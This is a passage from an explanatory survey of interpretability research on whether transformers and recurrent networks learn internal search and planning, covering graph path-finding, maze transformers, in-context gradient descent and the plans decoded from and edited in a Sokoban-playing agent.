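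In random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" training set, with equal shares of every lookahead and without the cues that make heuristics useful. They also tried star-shaped graphs, in which several chains lead out from the start. They trained a six-layer transformer on each kind of graph, using 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes.

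The network trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included such cases. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types. When trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads of 12 or less, the network could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no longer ones.

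The algorithm they found in the successful networks is faster than climbing one edge per layer. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets for all nodes at once. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the first layer records that 1 reaches 2, 2 reaches 3, and so on. The second combines "1 reaches 2" with "2 reaches 3" to get "1 reaches 3". The third combines "1 reaches 3" with "3 reaches 5", and the fourth combines "1 reaches 5" with "5 reaches 9" to get "1 reaches 9". The reach doubles with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps.

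To check this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time for each of 2,000 graphs to see which affected the answer, and altered the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. Merging accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks, but the same analysis didn't find it in an untrained one. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, so they searched less far than was theoretically possible. This would explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads not far beyond that.

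This is closer to search than tree climbing is. The network follows every branch and picks one that reaches the goal, so it has candidates and a test for choosing among them. The test only checks whether a branch reaches the goal, and the network doesn't rank the successful ones.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks 14 times at each graph size, with different random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task (at least 99.5% accuracy on the training data) fell almost to zero. Making the networks bigger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a plateau sooner, but the amount of training they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size.

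Letting the network write out its steps helped only in part. With depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone wouldn't produce robust search, but said that much larger models, a gradual curriculum or an architecture that reuses its layers might. Because all of these were small networks trained from scratch on one task, the results are better evidence of how hard the algorithm is to learn this way than of what large language models can do.

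### When the training data rewards a shortcut

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this sensitivity to training data. The task is to identify which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. One solution starts with a table, A, that has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a 1 for each node paired with itself. Multiplying the table by itself k − 1 times gives A^k, whose nonzero entries mark the pairs at most k steps apart. Each layer of a simplified transformer can multiply three copies of its current table, so the reach triples with each layer, from 3 steps to 9 to 27. The paper proves that such a model with L layers and no negative weights can reach 3^L steps and no further.

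An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes correctly predicted which nodes were connected in almost every new random graph, but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. In theory, two layers are enough for these graphs, because no path in them is longer than nine steps. The analysis of the simplified model suggests that the network had learned the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many edges.

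The proof shows that the network learns the shortcut from training examples that are too hard for it. On graphs whose longest distances are within the network's reach, gradient descent strengthens the multiplication algorithm. The algorithm gives wrong answers on graphs with longer distances, and there gradient descent strengthens the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer distances, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

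This probably isn't the whole explanation for the failures on large graphs. The six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues had more layers than its 41-node graphs required, so the eight-layer ones should have had enough for graphs of similar size. But it does show that a network's failure to search may come from its training examples rather than its architecture. When the architecture is the limit, accuracy drops quickly. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer was perfect on three-step problems but solved only 46.1% of four-step and 25.1% of five-step problems.

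Two results from 2026 are more encouraging about learning. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that two layers are enough for exact depth-first search if the network writes down the nodes it visits, whereas a single layer would have to be far wider. A transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can also look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before choosing a branch, or nine steps with six layers. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably curated examples, using an idealized form of gradient descent, and apply it to new graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for training by reward, in which an agent trained on trees of depth one and then depth two learns a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. Both proofs rely on a carefully designed course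 of training.

### Mazes: a map but no search procedure

The researchers who trained transformers on mazes had a more ambitious aim. Michael Ivanitskiy, who had worked with NicholasKees and janus, described the aim on the project page *Understanding Search in Transformers* as "finding, understanding, and re-targeting the search process" inside these networks. The team's 2023 post *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* explicitly connected the project to mesa-optimization.

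In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained networks to write out the shortest path through a maze. Each network received the maze as a shuffled list of connected squares, followed by a start and a target. The best network, with about 9.6 million weights, found exactly the right path in 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes. It reached the target in 99.2% of them, sometimes by going through a wall.

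The researchers could reconstruct almost the whole maze by using probes on the activations at a single position, just before the path begins. The probes worked best after the second layer, so the network assembles its map early. In a smaller network, they found an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions) that attended mainly to squares one open step from the current one. During training, the best network improved most sharply around the time its map became readable. But some other networks solved mazes well without a readable map, and the researchers hadn't shown that any network used its map.

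In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and analyzed them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, without being told which features to look for. Some of these features represented individual connections between squares. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, the transformer could route its path through that connection.

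Adding connections worked better than removing them, but in one network even adding succeeded in only 35% of cases. The edits are still good evidence that the networks use their maps. How the networks turn a map into a route is still unknown. Heuristics that read the same map would also produce a different route when a wall disappeared, so the edits don't distinguish heuristics from search. The edits also change the maze, not the network's goal. Neither paper found a search process, so there was nothing yet to retarget.

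### Fitting a model to the examples in a prompt

Other work studies optimization over a network's input. Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that transformers do this by running something like gradient descent in the forward pass.

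In the simplest case, the prompt contains N examples. Each pairs a list of numbers, xᵢ, with an answer, yᵢ, and the network has to predict the answer for a new input, x. The same hidden rule, y = w · x, produces every answer in a prompt: multiply each number in the input by a coefficient from the list w, and add up the results. Each prompt has a different w. The error of any guess at w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

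where Σ means adding up over the examples. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If the first guess is w = 0, the new guess is (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is therefore

w · x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A single layer of linear attention can make exactly the same prediction as a model trained for one step, without computing w explicitly. Linear attention leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer compares the new input with each example, multiplies the example's answer by the result, and adds up the products.

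For example, suppose the prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 2, and the input 2 with the output 4. With a step size of 0.4, the new w is (0.4/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. One step with a well-chosen size can find the rule exactly here because each input is a single number. Most of the paper's experiments use inputs of ten numbers, for which one step only approximates the rule.

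The researchers then trained a layer to see whether it would learn to do this. Its predictions were almost the same as those from one step of gradient descent, and they got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones the researchers had derived by hand. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up learning.

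These networks had trained directly on regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how developers train language models. Each item was a list of numbers, produced from the previous item by a rule that changed from sequence to sequence. The first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, which turned the sequence into a set of examples, and later layers fitted a model to those examples. The researchers also derived an algorithm and tuned it to predict well, not to imitate the networks. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, predictions improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as they did with three and seven steps of that algorithm.

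Researchers disagree about which algorithm this is. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method uses the curvature of the error (how its slope changes) as well as the slope. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, since the algorithm in the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues also corrects for curvature before taking a gradient step.

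The result also depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the data under which a one-layer linear transformer learns gradient descent, and finds that the network generally learns something else when the condition isn't met. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification and standard softmax attention, and suggests a related procedure, kernel gradient descent.

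Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers and present them as a concrete example of what Hubinger and colleagues described. The networks may still not be mesa-optimizers in the agentic sense that worries alignment researchers.

### Designed tasks and ordinary training

Vendrov's doubts about learned search allowed an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit. The balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues are close to an ideal case of that exception, so the search they found is compatible with his doubts about other tasks. Their results on random graphs give those doubts some support, because the same architecture didn't learn to search reliably when most examples were easy. Ordinary text contains many regularities that make shortcuts useful, but also a huge variety of problems, and path-finding experiments can't show which matters more.

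Failures under ideal conditions might be more informative. Saparov and colleagues designed their data to estimate an upper bound on how well transformers can learn to search, so if networks can't learn to search even on this data, ordinary training seems unlikely to do better. But the later work on training data weakens this argument, since networks that fail with one set of examples can succeed with a better one.

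A more direct approach is to study a model whose task doesn't specifically call for search. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a transformer that reasons in internal steps instead of writing its reasoning down. They gave it multiple-choice questions and decoded the probability it assigned to each answer at every step. The probability typically spread over several answers before one took the lead, and in 32% of cases the model later backtracked from its tentative choice. Cui and Ye describe this as a search that the model learned spontaneously. The pattern suggests search, but the leading answer could also change because evidence for another answer built up gradually, without the model working out the consequences of any candidate.

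## Behavioural evidence: a puzzle-solving agent that does better with more time to compute

Graphs and mazes involve little beyond the search problem itself. Sokoban, a puzzle game from the early 1980s, is a richer task, and researchers have trained an agent to play it from rewards alone. The first evidence that this agent plans was behavioral. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

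### A game with permanent mistakes

Sokoban is a puzzle game played on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. The player wins by getting every box onto a target.

The player cannot pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner never moves again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a long straight wall can only slide along it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. Boxes also get in each other's way, and one that reaches its target too early may block the only route to another target. A push can therefore bring a box closer to a target but make the level unsolvable, and this may become apparent only many moves later. The player sees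 the whole board throughout, so the difficulty is in working out the consequences of moves, not in discovering or remembering facts.

Most of this research uses Boxoban, a large set of computer-generated levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. Unfiltered levels come straight from the generator. Medium levels are those that a fairly weak trained network failed ten times, and hard levels are those that a stronger network failed ten times. The training set has 900,000 unfiltered levels, and the researchers test on separate levels.

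### The DRC agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory and learned "gates" that control what it keeps, overwrites and outputs. "Conv" stands for convolutional, which means the network applies the same weights at every square of the board, and each square receives information from itself and its eight neighbors. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square.

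The standard version, DRC(3,3), chooses a move as follows.

- An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers.
- Three ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights, update their memories in turn. All three receive the encoded board.
- The network runs through the same three layers twice more, with the same weights and the same board.
- The final layers turn the result into a policy and a value.

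If s is the memory, i the encoded board and f one pass through the three layers, the update for one move is

s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i)

That makes nine layer updates per move, and the memory carries over between moves, so by the tenth move the network could be building on a chain of 90 updates. Information would spread slowly if it could travel only one square per update, so each layer also receives a summary of its previous output across the whole board.

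Training uses IMPALA, a model-free algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than the value output predicted. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

### Planning as something an agent does

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, looking for three signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from a modest amount of data, and making good use of extra time. They deliberately avoided defining planning by an agent's inner workings, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

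The agent did well on the first two. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. The best of several rival networks with structures modeled on planning algorithms solved 84%. The agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers cut the training set to 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, compared with 33.5% worse for a smaller version of the network.

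These results show that the agent generalizes, but good heuristics can generalize too. The third sign is more specific to planning. Guez and colleagues made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents gained no information, but their networks kept updating their memories. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A plain LSTM without the board-shaped memory showed no such gain, so extra steps don't help every recurrent network.

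### Which levels gain

DeepMind had released the levels but not the trained agent. For *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave trained a new agent for two billion steps and published it. Their network has 1.29 million weights, few enough that researchers could realistically reverse-engineer it. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes the work as a first step toward detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and modifying them.

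The new agent solved 76.6% of medium levels when it had to move at once, and 81.3% when the researchers first showed it the opening position six extra times. More than six repetitions brought no further improvement. With the six extra steps, 6.87% of levels changed from failed to solved, and 2.23% changed from solved to failed. The agent also found a faster solution in about 19% of levels and a slower one in about 5%.

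To measure difficulty, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A* to find the shortest solution to each level. The more extra computing steps the agent needed to solve a level, the longer its shortest solution tended to be. The number of positions A* had to examine predicted the agent's need for extra steps much less well, perhaps because the network uses different heuristics from A*.

In one level, the agent fails if it moves at once. It pushes a box one square to the right and goes back for another, but by then a third can no longer reach its target. Given six extra steps to compute before moving, it begins with the second box and solves the level. The averages show the same pattern. On levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes than when it failed, and less time to place the fourth. These averages leave out boxes that the agent never placed,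 which may account for part of the difference. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent is greedy by default, carrying out a plan for some of the boxes before it has one for all of them. This could even be a good policy, because every step costs points and most levels are easy.

The losses are harder to reconcile with a textbook search, which can keep the best plan found so far and so shouldn't do worse with more time. In further tests on levels written by people, the agent solved one level with up to 16 extra steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level required 128 extra steps. The network may behave erratically when a board stays still for so long, because it rarely encountered this in training. On one training level, the agent endlessly puts one box on a target, removes it, and puts another box on the same target.

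The new agent, a recurrent network, also solved 42.8% of hard levels, compared with 26.2% for a ResNet, which has no memory and more than twice as many weights. Planning may not explain this gap, because versions of the two networks that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on harder ones. The recurrent network was better at Sokoban in general, with no special advantage on the levels where planning should matter most.

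### Pacing

When the agent isn't given extra steps to compute before moving, it sometimes seems to take them anyway. On one level it walks down, up, down, up and down again without touching a box, then solves the puzzle. When given six extra steps at the start, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behaviour "pacing" and propose that the agent does it to get more time to compute.

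They tested whether cycles, sequences of moves that return the game to an earlier state, give the agent more time to compute. If so, cycles should be most common before the agent commits to a course of action, and extra computing time should make them unnecessary. Most cycles did start within the first five moves, and giving the agent six extra computation steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

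A second test covered cycles anywhere in a level. The researchers found 13,702 of them and replaced each with an equal number of steps in which the agent stayed put and saw the same board. In 82% of cases, no new cycle began for at least as many steps as the old one had lasted. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then made exactly the same moves as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution. The cycles evidently helped mainly by giving the agent more time to compute.

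Pacing loses points, so training would reinforce it only if it helped. In the new agent's training, the penalty for each step was 0.1 points, ten times the penalty in 2019. A four-step cycle therefore lost 0.4 points, while finishing the level earned 10. Ignoring the lower weight that training gives to later rewards, the cycle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about four percentage points, or less, since the agent also keeps losing points on a failed level until time runs out.

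The way the benefit from extra steps changed during training fits this calculation. It appeared within the first 70 million training steps, less than 4% of the total, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the extra steps help less because the agent's heuristics improve until it needs less computation on easier levels, and because it also learns when to pace. Training agents with different step penalties would be a more direct test.

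It is less clear whether the agent paces *in order to* gain time. It might wander because it hasn't yet settled on a move, and stop once further updates to its memory settle the choice. Extra steps would remove the cycles in that case too. Under either explanation, the agent does useful computation while it paces. The researchers also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe scored 31% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 12.8% for always answering "yes", and they concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is pacing.

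### Trading layers for moves

If the network carries unfinished computation from one move to the next, it should need fewer layers per move. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested this by training similar Sokoban agents with and without memory between moves, keeping computation per move roughly equal. With the smallest compute budget, the best agent with memory had four layers and clearly outscored the best one without, which had eight. With the largest budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, while those with memory stopped benefiting from extra layers at about four. The board is always visible, so the agents don't need memory to track hidden facts. The most likely explanation is that memory lets later moves build on earlier computation.

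*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) builds variable computing time into the agent. Its transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly and acts when another loop would barely change its action probabilities. On Boxoban, it succeeded about twice as often as a transformer that had 16 times as many weights but didn't reuse its layers. In the levels it solved, it used more loops when more pushes remained. This resembles pacing, but the designers supplied the stopping rule. The DRC agent can't choose how long to compute before each move, so it can delay only by making extra moves.

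### Foraging in a larger world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for similar signs in a more open-ended setting. Their agents, which are also recurrent and model-free, live on a 96-by-96 grid but see only the 9-by-11 area around them. They must find water and cows, avoid predators, and sleep. The food in an area runs out, so they have to move on and come back later. They earn reward by keeping their health, food, water and energy above half.

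In a new world, the trained agents first explored in widening loops, then switched to fairly direct trips back to places where they had found food. They favoured places where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear decoder could use an agent's memory to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behavior without an explicit world model. It is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, because an agent that can't see most of its world needs memory just to find its way back to food. Its regular habits may also make its future position predictable, even if it doesn't represent where it is going. When the network wasn't also trained to report its current position, the decoder did no better than chance and the agents did worse in large worlds, so reward alone apparently didn't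 produce the representation.

### How a simple rule can also improve with time

The strongest behavioral evidence is still that the Sokoban agent does better when given extra steps to compute. This rules out the simplest alternative, a fixed set of reactions that the network finishes computing before its first move. But a heuristic can also take many steps to run, and *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that appears to use such a heuristic.

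The network is recurrent and convolutional, like the DRC agent, but it learned from solved 9-by-9 mazes instead of rewards. Its author, who was looking for examples of mesa-optimizers, ran it on a 33-by-33 maze and watched its output change over 40 iterations. It seemed to start by marking dead ends, which are squares with walls on three sides, and then to spread the marks back along each corridor. At a junction, the marks stopped until all but one branch were marked. In these mazes only one route connects any two points, so the squares left unmarked at the end were the solution.

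A blind alley three squares long takes about three iterations to fill, and one 20 squares long takes about 20. So the network does better with more time, and larger mazes take longer, just as levels with longer solutions did for the Sokoban agent. Yet filling each square depends only on its neighbors, and the network never compares one route with another. The author considers the network technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but thinks its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable learned optimizers.

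The Sokoban agent could be running a more elaborate process of the same kind. Its layers also pass information between neighboring squares, and repeated updates might gradually mark certain pushes as bad without the network representing a sequence of moves. Alternatively, the extra steps might let the agent extend a plan or compare several plans. All three processes would lead to more solved levels and less pacing. To distinguish them, researchers need to examine what the memory contains during those steps. They have since decoded plans from the agent's activations and read much of its algorithm from the weights.

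## Plans read from the puzzle agent's activations, and edited

Bush and colleagues investigated what the Sokoban agent does with extra computing time. They trained probes to read the agent's future moves from its memory, watched how the decoded moves changed as the network computed, and then wrote different moves into the memory to see whether the agent would carry them out.

The researchers trained their own DRC agent for 250 million steps. It has the same three-layer design as the agents already described, but its input is a code for the contents of each square on an 8-by-8 board instead of a picture. It solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels.

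### A map of arrows

A network could store a plan as a list, such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues guessed that this one would use a map instead, because its memory has the same layout as the board. They gave every square two labels:

- The agent label is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The box label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

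Each label is "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up, onto a target. The box label is "right" for the box's starting square and the next one, "up" for the third, and "never" for the target. The labels describe the agent's future behavior, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished the level.

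The main probe had just 160 weights and predicted a square's label from only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for that square. The researchers trained it on 3,000 levels and tested it on 1,000 others. Boxes never cross most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. For this reason, the researchers scored each direction separately with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

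The probe scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the second layer's memory for each of the four box directions. The same kind of probe trained on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes could also use the eight neighboring squares, scores on the raw board rose to about 0.4, while scores on the memory hardly changed. The agent's own steps were harder to predict, with scores of 0.80 to 0.84 on the third layer's memory and at most 0.23 on the raw board.

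The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of future actions. They trained much larger probes on a whole layer's memory to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent apparently has a map of where things will move, but no readable record of when. The map often doesn't show which of several routes the agent will follow first.

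### How the map fills in

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after each of the three rounds of computation the network does before a move. Lines of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Several lines could grow in the same round, which is easy for a convolutional network because it updates every square at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at the same time.

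The map also changed when a route wouldn't work. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor, and the agent couldn't then have reached another box or got beside the first one to turn it. Over the next few rounds, a longer route replaced the short one. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target for three rounds. One of the boxes couldn't reach any other target, and by the fifth round the arrows led the other box elsewhere.

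The researchers chose these hand-made levels because they show the process clearly, but the average results are consistent with them. In 1,000 levels, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps. Over the resulting 15 extra rounds, the map decoded from each of the three layers became a better prediction of the agent's later behavior.

A further experiment connects the growth of the map to a particular decision. Each level has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target wins a point but blocks the corridor, so the level is lost. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. The decoded maps show a possible reason. Arrows spread back from the far end of the corridor, and when they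 reached the entrance, the agent's planned first move changed from pushing the box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

The process also worked on boards unlike any in training. The map connected boxes to targets on levels with five or six boxes, and even on levels with no agent on the board, though in some of these it later faded. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in three of their five examples. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

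Bush and colleagues regard these revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are at least evidence that the map responds to obstacles and conflicts, but the agent could revise the map this way without comparing complete plans. For example, a rule that erased an arrow wherever the agent couldn't get behind the box would also remove a bad route and leave room for another.

### Writing in a different plan

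For each label, a linear probe has a list of weights, w, which it uses to score that label. The same list can serve as an edit. If g is the memory at one square, the edited memory is

g_new = g + w

Adding the probe's weights for "left" to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to read "left" there. If the network uses the same information, the agent's behavior should change too.

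Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short option. They then edited its activations to mark the squares of the short option "never" and the start of the long one with a single arrow. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long option. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

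| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, though results varied widely from one vector to another. The probe's vectors did much better in every layer. The researchers had marked only the start of the long option, and in their examples the network filled in the remaining arrows itself. When they left out the "never" marks, the edits worked less well, especially for the agent's path.

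The edits could also improve the agent's play. On 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could block, it solved none when it had to move immediately and most when it had extra time. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added only an arrow for the agent stepping onto the target at the entrance, as if the plan had already spread back from the far end. At the second layer, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to move the box aside and solve the level without extra time, even though it specified nothing about the box. The network evidently used the agent's future path to decide what to do with the box.

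The link between plans and extra time also appears during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. The better the probes could read a copy's map, the more additional medium levels that copy solved when given five extra steps. Copies that solved more levels with extra time also tended to have maps that improved more during that time. Many abilities develop early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of the edits.

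### Harder levels and larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues thought the hand-made levels were too simple, since most don't require long-term planning. They trained similar probes on their own agent, using the hard Boxoban levels. The probe for box directions scored an F1 of 86.4% and could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3%.

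Their edits were also more precise. If h is the memory and p is the probe's weights for the chosen direction, then h · p is the probe's score for that direction. The edit raises the score to a chosen level, α, with the smallest possible change to the memory:

h_new = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h · p)

If the score is already above α, it stays the same. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They tried to change individual steps in about 24,000 cases, and a box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of them. In some failures, the new direction would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

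Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, far below the rates in the earlier study, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues discouraged a whole path at every step, in levels with an easy alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed one step at a time in difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' result suggests that the box routes are the main plan, and that the agent works out its own steps largely from them. Bush and colleagues had suspected the same, because the decoded box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the decoded paths for the agent.

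Once the researchers stopped editing the agent's memory towards a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The network may be correcting a bad plan, but the researchers also suggest that this may happen because they edited only one square, so the rest of the memory still held information that contradicted the edit.

The probes also help explain pacing, the agent's habit of walking in circles before it commits to a plan. The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while it paces. At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. During cycles, F1 improved by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60, and the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. The researchers also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing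 still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often it replaced walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same.

To test how far the planning generalizes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the network's final layers, which accept only 10-by-10 boards, and used probes to choose actions instead. The remaining convolutional layers can run on a board of any size. The probes matched the original network's action only 78% of the time on medium levels, but the modified agent still solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It also solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that fit within the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16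 by 16 onward, no matter how much extra time it had.

Bush and colleagues describe this planning as search, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by their stricter definition. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but they didn't find several plans represented at once, and a probe trained to find a value for each plan failed. The network could still be comparing plans in a form their probes missed.

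### Other networks, and Mini PacMan

The DRC design suits Sokoban unusually well, so Bush and colleagues repeated parts of the study on a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Probes could read both kinds of arrow from it. Their scores improved until about the tenth block for box directions and about the sixteenth for the agent's directions, which suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. In four example levels, the map grew from block to block much as it does from round to round in the DRC agent, but it reached a complete solution by the tenth block in only two. Edits at the first block worked very well, although they had to be four times as strong.

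These results are preliminary, but they make it less likely that planning depends on recurrence. A network without memory has to rebuild its plan before every move, within a fixed number of layers.

The researchers also trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The original agent label hardly worked in this game. A version restricted to the next 16 steps did better, but its scores were still fairly low. The decoded paths often led to something specific, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, and large parts of them could change quickly. A plan that ends at the next pill has no fixed length, so a 16-step label fits it poorly. Bush and colleagues concluded that their labels were only correlated with whatever the agent actually used to plan.

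### Could AI research agents find the same thing?

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover these results. Chung also co-wrote the original study. Du and Chung gave a team of six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no web access and didn't receive the original paper. They worked in Station, a simulated research community where they could run experiments, publish papers and read each other's work.

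Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33, or 76%. They recovered almost all the findings about probing, but only 64% of those about how plans form and 61% of those about edits. They missed that plans grow from both boxes and targets. Two other research systems, given at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for. An AI model scored the reports, and in a blind check of six reports, one of the original paper's authors agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgments.

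Some of the models may have seen the original paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and their training data runs as late as January 2026. But the agents also had to produce experimental evidence to get credit, and they did so for nearly all the probing findings. This suggests that the map is easy to find for someone looking for the right kind of thing. It is weaker evidence about whether planning is common, because the agents were studying the same kind of network on the same game.

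### Does the probe find a plan or compute one?

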